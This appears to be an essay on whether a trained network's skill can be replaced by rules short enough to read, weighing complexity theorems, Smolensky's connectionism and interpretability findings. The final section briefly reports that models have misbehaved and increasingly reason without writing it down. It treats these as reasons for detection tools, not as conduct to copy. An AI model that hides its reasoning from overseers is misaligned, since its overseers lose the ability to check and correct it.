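In step 2, the term "expert system" covers every possible set of readable rules, but in step 3 it covers only the systems that people built, mostly by interviewing specialists. The failure of those systems shows that the rules people extracted this way were not good enough, but not whether rules that nobody has written would also fail.

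The same reasoning would have led to a false conclusion in chess. Deep Blue, which combined written rules with search, beat the world champion in 1997. In 1990 someone could have argued that this was impossible because any such program would be a chess program of the usual kind, and all programs of that kind were weaker than the champion.

Rules can also come from sources other than interviews. Nanda and colleagues studied a network's weights to find how it adds modulo 113. The method fits in a few lines, though no expert in arithmetic would have described it. GPT-4o produced a list of steps for tutors from what the tutors wrote to pupils, and the list worked somewhat better than the tutors' own account.

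Cheng argues against some of these routes. He says Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a model from explaining itself, and that if a larger model explained it, someone would have to explain the larger model. But Gödel's theorem concerns which statements a formal system can prove. It does not prevent a program from containing a complete description of itself, and programmers have long written programs that print their own text. People can also use the larger model's explanation without understanding that model, because they can test the rules it proposes against the smaller one.

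Even if the proof worked, it would not support Cheng's main claim, that the valuable capabilities are exactly the ones that rules cannot capture. A set of rules can be incomplete because it misses something trivial. Cheng cites Kambhampati's column in support, but Kambhampati's main complaint is that researchers make networks learn things for which people already have good rules. The column describes a system that learned to solve Rubik's cube from billions of examples, although simple rules govern the puzzle, so learning a skill from examples is not evidence that the skill has no rules.

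### Rules short enough to read

A more careful version of the argument limits the length of the rules:

1. People can use a set of rules only up to a certain length.
2. The shortest complete description of a large network's behaviour is much longer than that.
3. Any much shorter description gets the network's output wrong for at least one input.
4. So no rules that people can use describe the network completely.

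Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves step 3 using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. If f is the network's behaviour, g is the explanation and K is this length, the theorem is:

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x

Here c is a constant that does not depend on the network. To prove the claim, suppose g gave the same output as f for every input. The program for g would then also be a program for f, and it would be shorter than the shortest program for f, which is impossible.

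The theorem follows almost directly from the definition, and it does not limit how often the explanation is right. Suppose a network evaluates a million positions, and a one-line rule predicts its evaluation in all but 100 of them. If the exceptions follow no pattern, a complete description has to list them. Picking out one position in a million takes about 20 bits, so the list could take up to 2,000 bits. The one-line rule is much shorter and matches the network on 99.99 per cent of the positions.

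If the 100 exceptions are mistakes, the rule is also better than the network. Othello-GPT is an example. It gives some probability to illegal moves, so a complete description of it would have to include those errors. The rules of Othello are far simpler, and they differ from the network only where the network is wrong. A set of rules can therefore replace a network's skill without completely describing the network.

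A stronger result would show that short explanations are often wrong. Rao states one for random functions, such as a table of yes-or-no answers decided by coin tosses. Rao's theorem is that every explanation even slightly shorter than a large table gets at least a quarter of the answers wrong. That cannot be right, because a list of the first 90 per cent of the answers is shorter than the table and gets at most a tenth of them wrong. Rao's method of proof does establish the claimed error rate for explanations less than about 18 per cent as long as the table. But a trained skill is not like a random table, because a network that does well on new cases must have found some regularity, and earlier coin tosses don't help anyone predict the next one.

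Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring performance into the theorem. Leaving out small corrections, they prove that on average:

surprise + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the right output

All three quantities are measured in bits. The surprise is low when the system gives the right output a high probability. The complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces this output from the input. If the right outputs are complex and the system predicts them well, a completely faithful explanation must be long.

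The minimum length of the explanation depends on the size of the system's output. A program can always contain the output and print it, so the output's complexity is never much greater than its length. Nearly every chess move can be identified by two squares, which take 12 bits to specify. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a very short explanation of a chess network, and it doesn't require an explanation of a model that writes essays to be much longer than an essay. It also applies only to explanations that match the system exactly. Suzuki and Wang themselves recommend explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

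To show that no readable rules could replace a skill, someone would have to prove that every readable set of rules performs much worse than the network. None of these theorems proves this for chess or language. The best evidence is still experimental, such as the strength Stockfish gained from its network, and even that gain was measured against only one set of rules. Rao also shows that explanations can be much simpler if they cover only some of the inputs. For instance, a rule for rook endings can ignore the opening.

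### Units that affect one another

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, gives a different reason to expect that rules will fall short, which concerns the terms in which people write them:

1. Intuitive skill comes from a network of many simple units that influence one another through numerical connections.
2. A concept that people use corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit belongs to many patterns.
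3. Exact laws govern the units, but the patterns affect one another in complicated ways that usually have no exact law.
4. A description in terms of human concepts will therefore be incomplete, informal or only approximate.

One of his examples is a network that turns English verbs into the past tense. People would describe its task with words such as "go" and "went". The network represents "go" as a pattern over many features of sounds, such as a rounded sound with a front sound before it and a back sound after it. An exact account of what the network does has to refer to these features.

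Smolensky presents this as a hypothesis and does not try to prove it. He also accepts that ordinary computers can simulate such networks exactly, so he does not claim that the skill is beyond all description. The features that Lin and colleagues found in Leela fit the hypothesis well, since descriptions in words often could not predict when a feature would be active. The network that adds modulo 113 fits it badly, because short formulas can replace most of its neurons without any loss of accuracy, even though it also consists of interacting numerical units. Interaction among units therefore does not guarantee that a precise description will fail.

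Cheng makes a stronger claim than Smolensky. He thinks no set of discrete rules, however large, could describe a skill in which each factor depends continuously on all the others. His example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the Chinese classic *Zhuangzi*. The best angle for the cook's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force and angle of the previous cut.

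But mathematics can express mutual dependence briefly. In the equations x = 1 + y/2 and y = 1 + x/2, each quantity depends on the other, and both equal 2. A table of if-then rules is a poor way to express such cases because it grows so quickly. If each factor has ten possible settings, three factors need a thousand entries and 20 factors need 10²⁰, while a formula may still fit on one line. Trained networks are also already discrete. Computers often store each weight in 16 bits, which allows at most 65,536 values. Since a digital computer can run the network, discrete symbols can capture the skill.

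### Whether length alone makes a skill tacit

A general reply to all these arguments is that a trained network is a finite, explicit program. A skill is not tacit just because a network has it. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes ten game-playing networks whose weights were all derived by reasoning about the rules of each game instead of by training. The researchers checked six of the networks at every position that can arise.

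This reply proves only that a description of a large trained network exists. Suzuki and Wang calculate that the seven billion eight-bit weights of a small language model total 56 billion bits. A person reading nonstop at an ordinary speed would need more than 12 years to read that much text.

Length alone does not make something tacit, though. A long set of rules could still be usable if a person could look up its parts separately. A telephone directory is too long to remember, but anyone can use it because each answer is on a single line. Predicting a network's output from its weights would require a great many weights at once, and a single weight usually means nothing by itself. The second test therefore partly depends on the third.

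A short description can also be useless. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that AlphaZero's skill comes entirely from the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe. In principle, a short program could therefore reproduce the trained network exactly, if it also specified the random numbers used in training. By the measure in Rao's theorem, AlphaZero is simple, and step 2 of the argument about length is false for it. But the program would have to play millions of games against itself before choosing its first move, and reading it would not teach anyone how to judge a position. Finzi and colleagues propose instead to measure what an observer with limited computing power can learn. Rules that replace a skill therefore have to be quick enough to apply as well as short enough to read.

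### More than one way to divide a network

Even if researchers can divide a network into parts, other divisions may also work. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this on networks that had learned simple true-or-false functions and were small enough for the researchers to list and check every candidate explanation. They found that different sets of components could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single set could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also passed tests in which the researchers interfered with the network, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network's activity.

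This weakens any claim to have found *the* procedure that a network follows, but it does not show that the network has no separable parts. A network may have more than one correct breakdown, just as 12 is both 3 × 4 and 2 × 6. For example, the descriptions of Llama's addition as a collection of heuristics and as addition on circles may both pass the tests that researchers usually apply. An experiment can decide between two descriptions if they predict different results from some further interference with the network. Otherwise, the choice depends on which is more useful. It is uncertain how far the result extends to large networks, where nobody can list all the candidate procedures.

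### Research on large models

Interpretability researchers, who have the most reason to want complete explanations of neural networks, have recently made them less of a priority. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly been trying to understand networks fully by dividing them into parts and describing how the parts interact, but over the previous year had shifted much of its effort to work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. The team now also studies models at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

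Lindsey's reasons include both the difficulty of fully explaining a model and urgency. Models have misbehaved in ways that need investigating now. They also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Developers therefore need tools that detect particular problems inside a model, even if most of its computation remains unexplained.

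This is evidence that complete explanations of large models can't be produced in the next year or two at a price these companies are willing to pay. But a team could make the same choice if a complete explanation existed and would take decades to find, so the choice isn't evidence that such explanations are impossible.
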